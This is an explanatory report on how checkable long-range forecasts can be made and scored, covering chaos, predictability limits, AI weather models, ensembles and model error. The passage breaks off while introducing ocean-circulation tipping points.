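# Long-range prediction of complex systems, and how to make forecasts that can be checked

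## What makes a forecast checkable

Long-range forecasting means stating, years or decades ahead, what some part of the world will be like. People do it for the climate, population, economies, elections and technology. Most of these are complex systems, which have many interacting parts whose combined behaviour nobody can predict from any one part. You can learn almost nothing about next year's inflation from one shopper's plans, because inflation depends on how millions of shoppers, firms and banks respond to one another. Detailed predictions about such systems often fail, but a surprising number of predictions cannot be shown to be wrong, so they cannot be used to measure how often forecasts fail.

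In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) examined old forecasts that could be settled only ten years or more after they were made. He learned less than he had hoped, partly because so many forecasters had worded their claims too loosely to judge. He listed a few that were precise enough, including two about the year 2000. In 1980, forecasters predicted that world population would reach 6.35 billion by 2000, up 55 percent from 1975. In 1975, others predicted that NASA's tracking and data relay satellites, which pass signals between orbiting spacecraft and the ground, would "acquire and relay data at gigabit rates" by 2000.

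### Two forecasts for the year 2000

The population figure is the easier one to check. The World Bank series in FRED's *Population, Total for World* gives 6.16 billion people in 2000, so the forecast of 6.35 billion was about 190 million too high, an error of 3 percent. Nobody predicts such a number exactly, but the sentence Muehlhauser quotes gives no margin, such as "within 5 percent" or a range with odds, so readers have to decide for themselves how much error is too much.

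The figure used to check a forecast also changes, because demographers estimate the world total from national censuses, some of them years old, and later correct it. The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) counted 17 changes to the UN's estimate of the 1950 population in yearbooks published between 1951 and 1996. The United Nations' *World Population Totals for 1980* gives the UN's estimate for 2000, as of the 2002 revision, as 6.07 billion, about 90 million below the World Bank's current figure.

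That is enough to change who won. The 6.35 billion figure matches the one in the Global 2000 Report, a study President Carter ordered in 1977 and received in 1980, as EBSCO's *The Global 2000 Report Is Issued* confirms. Marion Clawson, who reviewed the study in Resources' *Entering the Twenty-First Century*, noted that its staff had two sets of population numbers. The US Census Bureau supplied the one they used. A team at the University of Chicago, with much the same method but its own assumptions about the spread of family planning, arrived at 5.88 billion. Against the 2002 estimate Chicago was closer, 190 million out where the Census Bureau was 280 million out. Against today's estimate the two errors swap places. (The UN's own 1980 projection, 6.12 billion, beat both of them on either count.)

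It is fairer to judge a forecast by whether it beat a baseline, a simple prediction such as "no change" or "the trend continues", than by whether it was right. By the World Bank's present figures, the world gained about 75 million people between 1974 and 1975. Adding 75 million every year gives 5.93 billion people in 2000, while keeping the percentage growth constant gives 6.46 billion. The 6.35 billion forecast was slightly closer to today's estimate than either baseline, with an error of 190 million compared with 230 million and 300 million. Measured against the 2002 estimate, however, it was less accurate than adding 75 million a year. The comparison is rough because it uses corrected figures that nobody had in 1980, but it makes a 3 percent error somewhat less impressive.

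It is also somewhat unclear what the Global 2000 staff were claiming. They described their results as "projections, not forecasts". A forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is, such as "it will probably rain here tomorrow". A projection states what will happen if certain conditions hold, in this case that governments continue their present policies. If a large country had started a family-planning drive in 1985 and cut its birth rate, the forecast would have been wrong, but the projection would not have been refuted. Clawson thought the distinction "mostly semantic" when analysts choose assumptions because they look reasonable, and he correctly expected most readers to ignore it. Time's *A presidential panel finds the global outlook extremely bleak*, published the week after the release, called the study "this particular forecast", and the version in Muehlhauser's list includes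 no condition. Anyone grading it as a projection would first have to decide whether policies had stayed the same, which is much harder than counting people.

The satellite forecast looks more like a yes-or-no question. In mid-2000 NASA launched the first of a new generation of relay satellites, with a top rate of 800 megabits (0.8 gigabits) per second, more than twice the older ones' rate, according to Satellite Today's *ILS Successfully Launches TDRS H* (2000). Wong, Gioannini and colleagues report in *Results from Preliminary NASA/GSFC Ka-Band High Data Rate Demonstrations for Near-Earth Communications* that the ground station in New Mexico could take at most 300 megabits per second over the new satellites' high-frequency links before an upgrade project that began in 2000. In a December 2002 demonstration, the engineers reached 600 megabits per second, but with signal losses they called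 unacceptable for a practical service.

So on its most natural reading, the forecast failed. Someone could still defend it, because Wong and colleagues also put the capacity of the new satellites' widest links at 1.2 gigabits per second or more, and one of those satellites was in orbit by the end of 2000. The forecast's wording leaves unclear whether a link counts if nothing on the ground can use it, and whether "relay" covers the whole path or only the part in space.

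A checkable forecast is worded so that people who disagree about the future would agree afterwards on whether it came true. Its resolution criteria are the written rules that name the source, the threshold and the date. Even a forecast about a number as public as world population needs them. A prediction made in 2020 that the world would reach 8 billion people by the end of 2022 would have been right by the UN's count, which reached that mark on 15 November 2022 (DataReportal, *Digital 2026*). It would have been wrong by the US Census Bureau's count, which didn't reach 8 billion until 2023 (*World Population Day*, 2026).

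A scenario, a connected account of one possible future, may contain dozens of separate forecasts. By Clawson's summary, Global 2000 described a world in 2000 with 6.4 billion people, 17 percent less forest and, in poorer countries, lives 18 percent longer. Any one of those forecasts could come true while the others failed, so a single verdict on the whole scenario would not mean much.

### What would count against it

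The idea behind checkable forecasts comes from the philosophy of science. Popper (1963) wrote in *Science as Falsification* that in the autumn of 1919 he began asking what makes a theory scientific. He answered that a claim "does not speak about reality" unless some possible observation would count against it.

The encyclopedia entry *Falsifiability* explains the logic. If a hypothesis implies that we will observe something, and we look and don't find it, the hypothesis is false. If we do find it, the hypothesis has passed a test but isn't proven, since it may still fail others. The claim "the UN's 2002 revision will show between 6.2 and 6.5 billion people in 2000" rules out every number outside that range, so it is false, because the revision showed 6.07 billion. No one could name in advance an observation that would contradict "Population will put serious pressure on resources", so its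 author can defend it whatever happens.

A single event can refute a probability forecast only if the forecast was exactly 0 or 100 percent. Suppose a forecaster gives a government a 70 percent chance of falling within the year, and it survives. Its survival does not contradict the forecast, which left a 30 percent chance of that outcome. A collapse would not have proved the forecast right either.

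An observer can test probability forecasts only as a batch. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70 percent chance, and those probabilities are accurate, about 70 of the events should happen. If the events are independent, the count will fall between 61 and 79 about 95 percent of the time. A count of 50 or lower would occur by chance less than once in ten thousand tries, so it would be reasonable to conclude that the forecaster's 70 percent is too high. Ten forecasts provide a much weaker test, because even an accurate forecaster will see five or fewer of the ten events happen about 15 percent of the time. Links between events also weaken the test, since twenty forecasts that all depend on one war are closer to one forecast than to twenty. Both problems affect long-range work, where forecasts come due slowly and often in clumps.

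A forecaster has to state a number because a track record can't be judged without one. Muehlhauser gives the case of someone whose predictions come true half the time. That record is just what it should be if the person claimed 50 percent confidence in each prediction, but terrible if they claimed 90 percent.

### Scoring a probability

To grade a batch, one scores each forecast and takes the average. The most common method is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 90 percent scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Saying 50 percent every time earns 0.25 whatever happens. (Some authors add up the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles every score, so it pays to check which version a table uses.)

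The main alternative is the logarithmic score, −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A lower score is better, as before.

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
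| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The Brier score and the logarithmic score differ mostly in how they treat misplaced certainty. If an event fails to happen, a forecast of 100 percent gets only a slightly worse Brier score than a forecast of 99 percent. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for the 100 percent forecast is infinite, so no run of later successes can repair the forecaster's average. That matches the logic of refutation, since a forecaster who says "100 percent" has ruled the other outcome out, but it is also harsh on someone who merely rounded up.

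Both are proper scoring rules. A rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on what the forecaster says, and the squared term reaches its minimum of zero when p = q. So forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and reporting a higher or lower number makes it worse. The logarithmic score has the same property.

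It is easy to invent a scoring rule that is not proper, meaning one that can reward forecasters for stating probabilities they don't believe. Suppose the score is the gap between probability and outcome, without squaring, and lower is better. A forecaster who believes 70 percent and reports it expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. By reporting 100 percent instead, the same forecaster expects 0.30. Under that rule, everyone who cares about the score will exaggerate, and the people running the exercise will collect false certainties. This is a real hazard, since Muehlhauser found that some forecasting studies were designed to check accuracy but did not use a proper rule.

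### Calibration and discrimination

An average score mixes two skills, and a forecaster can have one without the other. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The technical literature calls discrimination "resolution", but this report uses that word only for settling forecasts.

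That forecaster needs a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable cases. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues studied forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about changes in countries' borders and nuclear-weapons status up to 25 years ahead. The researchers chose subjects where change was rare but not unheard of, with base rates between 5 and 25 percent over 25 years.

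In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 10 will have their borders change. A forecaster who knows only this base rate gives every country a 10 percent chance. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because borders did change in 10 percent of the countries, but they have no discrimination, because stable island states got the same number as countries on the brink of civil war. Their average Brier score is 0.09.

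A regional specialist does better by sorting the countries. She gives 20 unstable countries a 40 percent chance of change, and 8 of them change. She gives the other 80 a 2.5 percent chance, and 2 change. She is just as well calibrated, so the improvement in her score, to 0.0675, comes entirely from discrimination.

Suppose another forecaster sorts the countries into the same two groups but gives them probabilities of 80 percent and 20 percent. His average score is 0.124, which is worse than that of the forecaster who knew only the base rate. His probabilities differ from the real frequencies by an average of 22 percentage points, and this error worsens his score by more than sorting the countries improves it.

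Good calibration alone is therefore easy to achieve. Muehlhauser gives the example of a person who stays well calibrated indefinitely by predicting, with 50 percent confidence each time, that a fair coin will land heads. Scores are also hard to compare between subjects. He points out that people who forecast sports or weather may have better Brier scores than people who forecast rare disasters simply because their questions are easier. A score is informative when compared with a baseline's score on the same questions, and even the simple baseline of always predicting the base rate can be harder to beat than one might expect. Tetlock and colleagues recount that in Tetlock's earlier, larger study of political experts, specialists working in their own fields had trouble beating base-rate extrapolation on changes of leader, changes of policy and the main economic indicators.

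## Estimate how far ahead small errors leave the details predictable

A detailed forecast can beat a base rate only while measurements of the system's present state still help to predict what comes next. Weather forecasters know more than most about how long that lasts, because they issue new forecasts every day and soon learn how accurate they were. Today's winds and clouds strongly affect tomorrow's temperature, and they also affect the temperature on a particular afternoon three months from now, but nobody can measure today's weather well enough to use it to forecast that far ahead. How long the details stay predictable depends on the initial-condition error, which is the gap between the true present state and the state a model starts from, and on how fast that gap grows.

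### Lorenz's three equations

In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, Lorenz (1963), a meteorologist at MIT, studied a drastically simplified layer of fluid, warmer at the bottom than at the top. Warm fluid rises, cools and sinks again, so the layer turns over in rolls. Three numbers describe it. X is the strength of the turning motion, Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and Z measures how far the temperature departs from a steady change with height. They obey fixed rules:

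dX/dt = −10X + 10Y

dY/dt = −XZ + 28X − Y

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

The values of X, Y and Z at one moment determine all later values, with no randomness. Yet when Lorenz ran the equations on a computer, the simulated fluid behaved regularly for only about 1,650 steps, in slowly growing swings. After that, it reversed direction at irregular intervals, sometimes after one swing and sometimes after three or more.

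Lorenz noticed that each peak in Z almost exactly fixed the height of the next peak, and he boiled the pattern down to a rule that anyone can try with a calculator. Take a number between 0 and 1. If it is below one half, double it. If it is above one half, double it and subtract the result from 2. Here are two sequences that start 0.001 apart:

| Step | First sequence | Second sequence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
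| 0 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.548 | 0.552 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.192 | 0.208 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 0.768 | 0.832 | 0.064 |
| 8 | 0.928 | 0.672 | 0.256 |
| 9 | 0.144 | 0.656 | 0.512 |
| 10 | 0.288 | 0.688 | 0.400 |

The gap doubles at every step until it covers half the available range. Then it has no room left to double, and the first sequence is useless for predicting the second. A system with fixed rules is called chaotic if tiny differences grow like this. Lorenz concluded that no method could predict the weather beyond some point in the future without exact knowledge of present conditions. He could not tell how far off that point was, and wrote that for the real atmosphere it might be "a few days or a few centuries".

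### The growth law

While an error is small, it grows on average by a constant percentage per day:

error(t) = error(0) × e^(λt)

Here t is time and λ is the growth rate. The error doubles every 0.693/λ days. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon T, the time until the error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate:

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

Suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day, and the initial temperature is wrong by 0.1 °C. The error is 0.2 °C after two days, 0.4 °C after four, 0.8 °C after six, 1.6 °C after eight and 3.2 °C after ten. If the largest acceptable error is 3.2 °C, the forecast is useful for ten days.

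With instruments ten times better, the initial error would be 0.01 °C and the horizon would rise from 10 days to about 16.6. A tenfold improvement adds only 6.6 days because it offsets just 3.3 doublings. The next tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days, and adding 30 days to the original horizon would take measurements about 33,000 times better. A slower growth rate would help far more, since doubling every four days would extend the ten-day horizon to twenty, but forecasters can't control that rate.

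The law describes an average, and particular days can differ from it a lot. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, illustrates this with Lorenz's 1963 equations. A small ring of nearby starting points keeps its size if it begins in one region, but stretches until its points are scattered across the whole system if it begins in another. So a forecaster may be able to predict two weeks ahead in one month and only one week ahead in the next.

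### When better measurement stops helping

The growth law sets no absolute limit on prediction, since good enough measurements can extend a forecast as far ahead as anyone likes. In 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere does have a limit, which better measurements cannot remove. He gave a talk on the idea in 1972, in which he asked whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas.

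His reasoning starts from the fact that small things change faster than large ones. As Palmer explains it, errors in the position and strength of a storm system 1,000 km across double about every three days. Errors in a single cloud double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the cloud double faster still. Because these motions affect one another, errors in the clouds eventually cause errors in the storm.

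Palmer turns this into arithmetic. Imagine perfect observations fed into a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air inside each box as uniform. (In the best global models the boxes are about 10 km across.) Say the model can predict storms seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes confines the error to smaller motions, but there it grows twice as fast, so the improvement buys three and a half days. Halving them again buys half as much. The total is

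7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

however small the boxes become. Under the 1963 equations every tenfold improvement adds the same number of days, whereas here each improvement adds less than the last and the sum never passes two weeks.

Nobody has proved that the exact equations of fluid motion behave this way. The argument holds only if errors spread from small scales to large ones and double faster at smaller scales, as Rotunno and Snyder explain in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (2008). They also describe the main objection to Lorenz's calculation, that he used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasized results for a distribution of energy across scales that physicists associate with three-dimensional turbulence.

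Today's forecasts may also fail because of large-scale errors in their starting conditions. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms and found that the starting errors were greatest in the largest patterns. Such errors can spoil a forecast even if no tiny disturbance grows large enough to affect it.

*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) shows how both accounts can be right. Selz and Craig ran a conventional physics-based model called ICON with starting errors ranging from today's typical size down to a thousandth of it. As they cut the errors to about a tenth of today's size, the horizon lengthened steadily, as the growth law predicts. Beyond that point, each further cut lengthened it less, and it levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact figure depends on how much disagreement between runs a user will tolerate.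 Selz and Craig set the limit at a quarter of the eventual maximum, measured as energy in the winds. These results suggest that weather services could still benefit from about a tenfold improvement in measurement before the butterfly effect limits further gains.

### Where the two-week figure came from

*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (Shen et al., 2024) traces the limit, usually credited to Lorenz, to a 1966 report by Charney and others for a US National Academy of Sciences panel. The panel wanted to know whether a worldwide observing programme was feasible, and it experimented with the atmospheric models of the day. In a model built at UCLA by Mintz and Arakawa, errors doubled every five days. From this the panel extrapolated a limit of about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer.

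At that rate, an error doubles only 2.8 times in two weeks, growing about sevenfold. So the two-week estimate depended on a crude model and on how large the panel assumed the initial errors were. In one set of runs, all predictability in the Northern Hemisphere vanished after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the kind of error the modellers introduced. Lorenz later suggested "perhaps three weeks" and warned that he could not rigorously defend his assumptions. Shen and colleagues compare the two-week limit to Moore's Law, the rule of thumb about the growth of computing power, because they regard it as a reasonable extrapolation from limited evidence rather than fundamental physics.

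Still, the figure has held up well despite its weak basis. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) lists later estimates from more realistic models. In one, the horizon is about 15 days outside the tropics if forecasters could cut today's starting errors tenfold. In others, errors level off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

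A forecaster can estimate how fast small errors grow from existing forecasts. Lorenz (1975) said theory could not supply this rate, and in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model* (1982) he estimated it from forecasts already issued by the European weather centre, ECMWF. For each of 100 days, he compared forecasts for that day made at different ranges, such as seven and eight days ahead. The two forecasts started from slightly different information, so the growth of such differences with range showed how fast small errors grow in the model. This gave an upper bound on how far ahead the weather could be predicted. Comparing the forecasts with the actual weather gave a lower bound, since forecasters had already achieved that much. Lorenz concluded that ten-day forecasts could become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time. Anyone who repeatedly forecasts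 the same date with the same model can make the same comparison.

### A month of weather, fitted in hindsight

A recent claim against the two-week limit involves GraphCast, a neural network trained on decades of past weather. Lam and colleagues reported in *GraphCast* (2022) that it produced a ten-day global forecast in under a minute and beat the most accurate conventional system for making single forecasts on 90 percent of 1,380 measures.

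Software can calculate how a change in any of GraphCast's inputs would alter the error of its forecast. Vonich and Hakim, who first released their study in 2025, used this to work backwards from the weather that actually occurred. They took 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and treated each one as follows:

1. They ran GraphCast from ERA5, a standard reconstruction of past weather.
2. They compared the forecast with what ERA5 shows for every sixth hour afterwards.
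3. They calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, and made those changes.
4. They repeated this up to 100 times over the first two days of the forecast, then extended the window in stages to 14 days.

Adjusting the starting states cut the squared error at ten days by 86 percent on average, which means the typical miss shrank by about 63 percent. The squared error fell by at least 77 percent in every case. Forecasts from 61 of the starting times used more precise arithmetic and starting states tuned to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard for matching large-scale pressure patterns, and they kept some detectable skill for 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in measuring the atmosphere.

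Every time they looked, Vonich and Hakim found a starting state that gave a skilful forecast beyond two weeks. They argue that no such state should exist if small-scale errors imposed a two-week limit. They think that errors in small motions may affect the largest weather patterns only weakly.

Vonich and Hakim chose each starting state knowing what weather followed, and each state contains about 10.8 million adjustable numbers. A change that improves the forecast may bring the starting state closer to the truth, or it may only cancel out an error in GraphCast. To find out which, they ran a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, from the same tuned states. If the states were more accurate, both models' forecasts should have improved. Pangu-Weather's improvement peaked at 21 percent, on day four, when GraphCast's was 62 percent. Pangu-Weather can't use all the information in a GraphCast starting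 state, which explains some of the gap but probably not most of it.

Forecasters can't use this method to predict the weather a month ahead today, because it requires data from the coming weeks. A fixed correction would avoid that requirement, and Vonich and Hakim tested one by averaging all 732 adjustments. The average made physical sense, because it strengthened the circulation of air between the equator and the subtropics, which other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5. But adding it to the starting conditions of every forecast reduced the error by only 1 to 2 percent over 30 days. Almost all the benefit came from adjustments specific to one date, and nobody has yet found a way to identify those in advance.

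In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), the same two researchers tuned GraphCast itself for forecasts from 36 starting dates in 2017, leaving the starting conditions unchanged. Tuning a small part of the model cut the error over ten days by 76 percent, compared with 79 percent for tuning the starting conditions. When two corrections work about equally well, the success of one is poor evidence that it fixed the actual source of the error. Allowing the model a different correction for each day cut the error by 87 percent, but the researchers suspected overfitting, meaning that the corrections fit the chance details of one stretch of weather and wouldn't help with any other. They now say that this raises doubts about whether their 30-day forecasts are evidence of a longer limit.

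GraphCast can track a month of real weather from a suitably chosen start, contrary to many people's intuitions about chaos. This does not show that the atmosphere is predictable for a month.

### The missing butterflies

Another reason for doubt is that GraphCast may lack the process that is supposed to set the limit. Selz and Craig tested six AI weather models by starting groups of five runs from states that differed by a thousandth of the normal uncertainty. In the most detailed version of ICON, the energy of the wind differences grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours, mainly where rain was falling. None of the AI models reproduced this growth in a physically consistent way.

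Small errors showed no early burst of growth in Pangu-Weather or a larger model called Aurora. Taken at face value, this result implies that better measurement could extend forecasts indefinitely. In GraphCast, errors did grow quickly at first, and the limit was about 15 days. But the growth came from tiny numerical errors in the graphics processors that ran the model, and it appeared all over the map instead of in the storms. The limit also moved to about 17 days on an ordinary processor, even though a limit set by the atmosphere shouldn't depend on the computer.

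Selz and Craig blame the training data. Reconstructions of past weather contain errors about a thousand times larger than the differences in this test, so a model trained on them has no examples of how such small differences grow. They add that this probably does little harm to everyday forecasts, because the starting errors there are large.

It matters a great deal for the 30-day result, however. Vonich and Hakim can fairly answer that they matched real weather, not another run of GraphCast, and that a month of agreement needs some explanation. Overfitting is one possible explanation. A good test, which they mention as a next step, would be to run a physics-based model that does contain the butterfly effect from the tuned starting conditions. Until someone does this, the physics-based estimates seem the safer guide, although Selz and Craig used only one starting date, 26 June 2021, and their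 most detailed simulation needed too much computing to run long enough to locate the limit.

### What AI models do after the details are gone

An AI weather model will go on producing forecasts for as long as someone feeds its output back in. Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, ran eight of them for two simulated years, in steps of six hours, and recorded when each one failed. They looked for values that grow without bound, for a lost seasonal cycle, and for too much energy in patterns smaller than 400 km. These are their results for air temperature near the ground, in days:

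| Model | Values grow without bound | Seasonal cycle lost | Too much fine-scale energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | over 730 | over 730 | over 730 |
| SFNO | over 730 | over 730 | over 730 |
| DLESyM | over 730 | over 730 | over 730 |
| Pangu-Weather | over 730 | 126 | over 730 |
| GraphCast | 370 | 156 | 37 |
| AIFS | 268 | 516 | 226 |
| FourCastNet | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| FuXi | 5 | 109 | 12 |

The results vary by quantity as well as by model. Even Aurora lost the seasonal cycle of humidity high in the atmosphere after 161 days. Lehmann and colleagues also found only a moderate link between a model's error over one forecast step and how accurately it simulated the seasons years later.

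Stable models are easier to misread than ones that break down. Two hundred days into a run, Aurora still produces plausible weather for the time of year, with storms in sensible places. But when Lehmann and colleagues gave it January weather labelled with a June date, its output shifted to June conditions within days. It even produced realistic weather after they started it from a picture of a cat. Two hundred days in, the calendar date determines most of the model's output, and the individual storms are invented. They may be useful for studying what sort of weather is possible, because averages can remain predictable after details no longer are, but they are useless for forecasting the weather on a particular day.

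### From growing errors to a stated range

Forecasters can't remove the initial error, but they can see how it affects a forecast. They run the model many times from slightly different starting states, all compatible with the observations. This set of runs is called an ensemble. *A look at some details of the growth of initial uncertainties* (Lorenz, 2005) defines the uncertainty as the typical (root-mean-square) distance of the ensemble's members from their average. Weather services typically use about 50 members, according to Palmer. The members stay closer together when the atmosphere is in a more predictable state, so the ensemble gives a separate horizon for each day's forecast.

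Suppose an ensemble contains 50 forecasts of the noon temperature in one city. Sorting them and dropping the five lowest and the five highest gives an 80 percent range. Two days ahead, that range might run from 17.8 to 18.3 °C. If its width doubles every two days, the range will be 8 degrees wide by day ten, perhaps from 14 to 22 °C. If 15 of the 50 forecasts include rain, the forecast chance of rain is 30 percent.

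The ensemble's spread also shows how far ahead a detailed forecast is worth making. Suppose that in past years the temperature on the target date fell between 13 and 23 °C four times out of five. Once the ensemble's range is about that wide, the forecast adds almost nothing to the historical record, which is the baseline it has to beat. The average of the members stays useful for longer than a single run, because their random errors partly cancel. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that ensemble forecasts keep some skill for about 23 days.

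A forecast with a stated range lets people act before they are sure. Palmer describes relief agencies that once waited for a disaster before they sent food, medicine and shelter. Now they decide beforehand what probability of extreme weather justifies the cost, and they send supplies when the ensemble forecast gives a higher probability. If sending supplies early costs $1 million and saves $5 million whenever a flood arrives, it pays on average when the probability of a flood is above 20 percent.

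Forecasters can grade these ranges in batches, like other probability forecasts. If only 60 of 100 outcomes fall inside their 80 percent ranges, the ensemble is too narrow. Better estimates of the starting error may not fix this, because 50 runs of one model share all of that model's mistakes.

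## Find what the model leaves out

If a model doesn't work the way the world does, every run in an ensemble can predict the same thing and be wrong. A model can also work for decades and then fail because people change their behaviour or invent something.

### A slightly wrong pond

Model error is the gap between how a system works and how the model represents it. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that even a tiny model error can make a probability forecast worse than useless. In 1814, the mathematician Laplace imagined a being that could calculate the whole future because it knew the laws of nature and the exact present state of the world. Frigg and colleagues give this demon two apprentices, who can calculate as fast as it can but have imprecise measurements. The senior apprentice knows the true laws, while the freshman's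 laws are slightly wrong.

The demon asks them to forecast the fish in a pond. Let x be the number of fish as a share of the most the pond can hold, and let u stand for x(1 − x). The value of x a week later is

freshman's rule: 4u

true rule: 3.92u + 0.32u²

From the same starting value, the two rules never differ by more than 0.005 after one week. Suppose x starts at exactly 0.3. After one week the freshman's rule gives 0.840 and the true rule gives 0.837. After eight weeks they give 0.45 and 0.35, and after ten weeks 0.04 and 0.35. The freshman's starting figure was exact, but he predicts an almost empty pond when it is a third full.

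Both apprentices know about chaos, so they forecast with ensembles. Each takes 1,024 starting points close to the measured value, runs them forward, and counts how many land in each of 32 equal ranges. In Frigg and colleagues' first example, the two sets of probabilities overlap fairly well after two and four weeks. After eight weeks they hardly overlap, so the freshman is nearly certain of outcomes that won't happen. When Frigg and colleagues repeated the exercise from 2,048 random starting points, the freshman's eight-week probabilities were roughly right in only about a quarter of cases, and almost half were about as bad as in the first example. They call this the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect.

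A simulation shows how much money such errors can lose. The freshman opens a casino that takes bets on the pond four weeks ahead, when his probabilities still look close to the true ones, and he sets the payouts from those probabilities. If he gives an outcome a 1 percent chance, a winning £1 bet pays £100, and if its true chance is 10 percent, gamblers get back £10 on average for every £1 they stake. The gamblers knew no more than he did. Each bet a tenth of their money every round on outcomes in one band of probability, such as 1/16 to 1/8. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine gamblers had at least ten times what they started with. In 2,048 further games, the casino started with £1 million each time and never lasted much beyond 40 rounds.

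The freshman could stay in business only by setting every payout as if the outcome were at least 20 percent likely. When the minimum was 5 percent, two gamblers still beat him. With either minimum, his numbers for an event and its opposite could add up to more than 100 percent, so they were no longer probabilities. The remedy is crude, but it shows that his losses came from outcomes the model wrongly treated as nearly impossible.

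### How often this happens

The result of the fish example depends on how well the apprentices measure the pond. Under the freshman's rule, small errors double each week on average. An error of 0.005 in the first week can grow to about 0.6 by the eighth, while a starting uncertainty of 0.001 grows only to about 0.26, so the ensemble is too narrow to cover the error. If the starting uncertainty had been 0.02, the ensemble would have covered the whole pond by the sixth week, when the first week's error had grown only to about 0.16. The freshman's forecast would have been vague, but not badly wrong. Model error therefore does the most harm when measurements are good, because forecasters then have reason to state narrow ranges.

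Frigg and colleagues think the problem is widespread. Their argument relies on structural stability. A system is structurally stable if small changes to its equations leave the overall pattern of its behaviour the same. In 1966 the mathematician Stephen Smale proved that some systems are neither structurally stable nor close to any system that is. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model, in which effects are not proportional to causes, should have to show that the model is structurally stable. They admit that they have not rigorously proved that models without structural stability always give wrong probabilities.

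Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2019), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, accept that model error sometimes destroys a forecast faster than chaos does, but they ask how often this happens. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, sets out their objections. A forecaster can use the growth rate of chaos to estimate when it will ruin a forecast, but a lack of structural stability has no such rate and might make no difference until long after the period of interest. Structural stability also concerns the shape of a system's behaviour rather than distances, so a model could lack it and still stay close to the truth.

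Lam answers that a difference in shape can matter to a decision even if nobody can put a rate on it. But he also notes that Smale's theorem allows classes of stable climate models, and that requiring proof of stability might rule out most of the climate models in use. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that the criticisms fail. According to Lam, both sides agree that model error is a worry in some cases but disagree about how many.

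The pond example shows that a nearly right model does not always give nearly right probabilities. It does not show that a particular climate or economic model is misleading at a particular horizon, which has to be checked case by case. Even in the pond, the two sets of probabilities grew similar again after 16 and 32 weeks, when both had spread out into the system's long-run pattern. Frigg and colleagues warn against counting on this for the climate, because its long-run pattern is changing. They mainly criticized UKCP09, a British project that offered forecasts as detailed as the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080.

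Model error affected forecasts of both Hurricane Sandy and the ozone layer. About a week before Sandy struck New Jersey in October 2012, the European weather centre's model predicted that it would turn towards the coast, while the main American model predicted that it would head out to sea. Bassill (2014) later traced the difference mainly to how the models represented rain clouds too small for their grids, not to their starting data. A forecaster can spot this kind of error by comparing models from different teams. If the models differ by more than the spread within each model's ensemble, model error probably matters more than measurement error.

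In the early 1980s, models predicted that industrial chemicals would destroy a few percent of the ozone layer over many decades. In 1985 Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported that spring ozone above their Antarctic station had already fallen by about a third. The models all left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles in the cold polar stratosphere. Comparing or averaging the models would not have revealed this shared omission, which was discovered only through measurements that the modellers had not used.

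### Thresholds, and the date of a collapse

A system that has changed gradually for a century can still change suddenly. A tipping point is a threshold at which a system shifts from one stable state to another, and slightly reducing whatever pushed it there won't bring it back. The most disputed example is the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), the currents that carry warm surface water north and return cold water at depth. Salty water is dense, so it sinks in the north and draws more salty water after it. Fresh meltwater weakens the sinking, so less salt arrives and the sinking weakens further.

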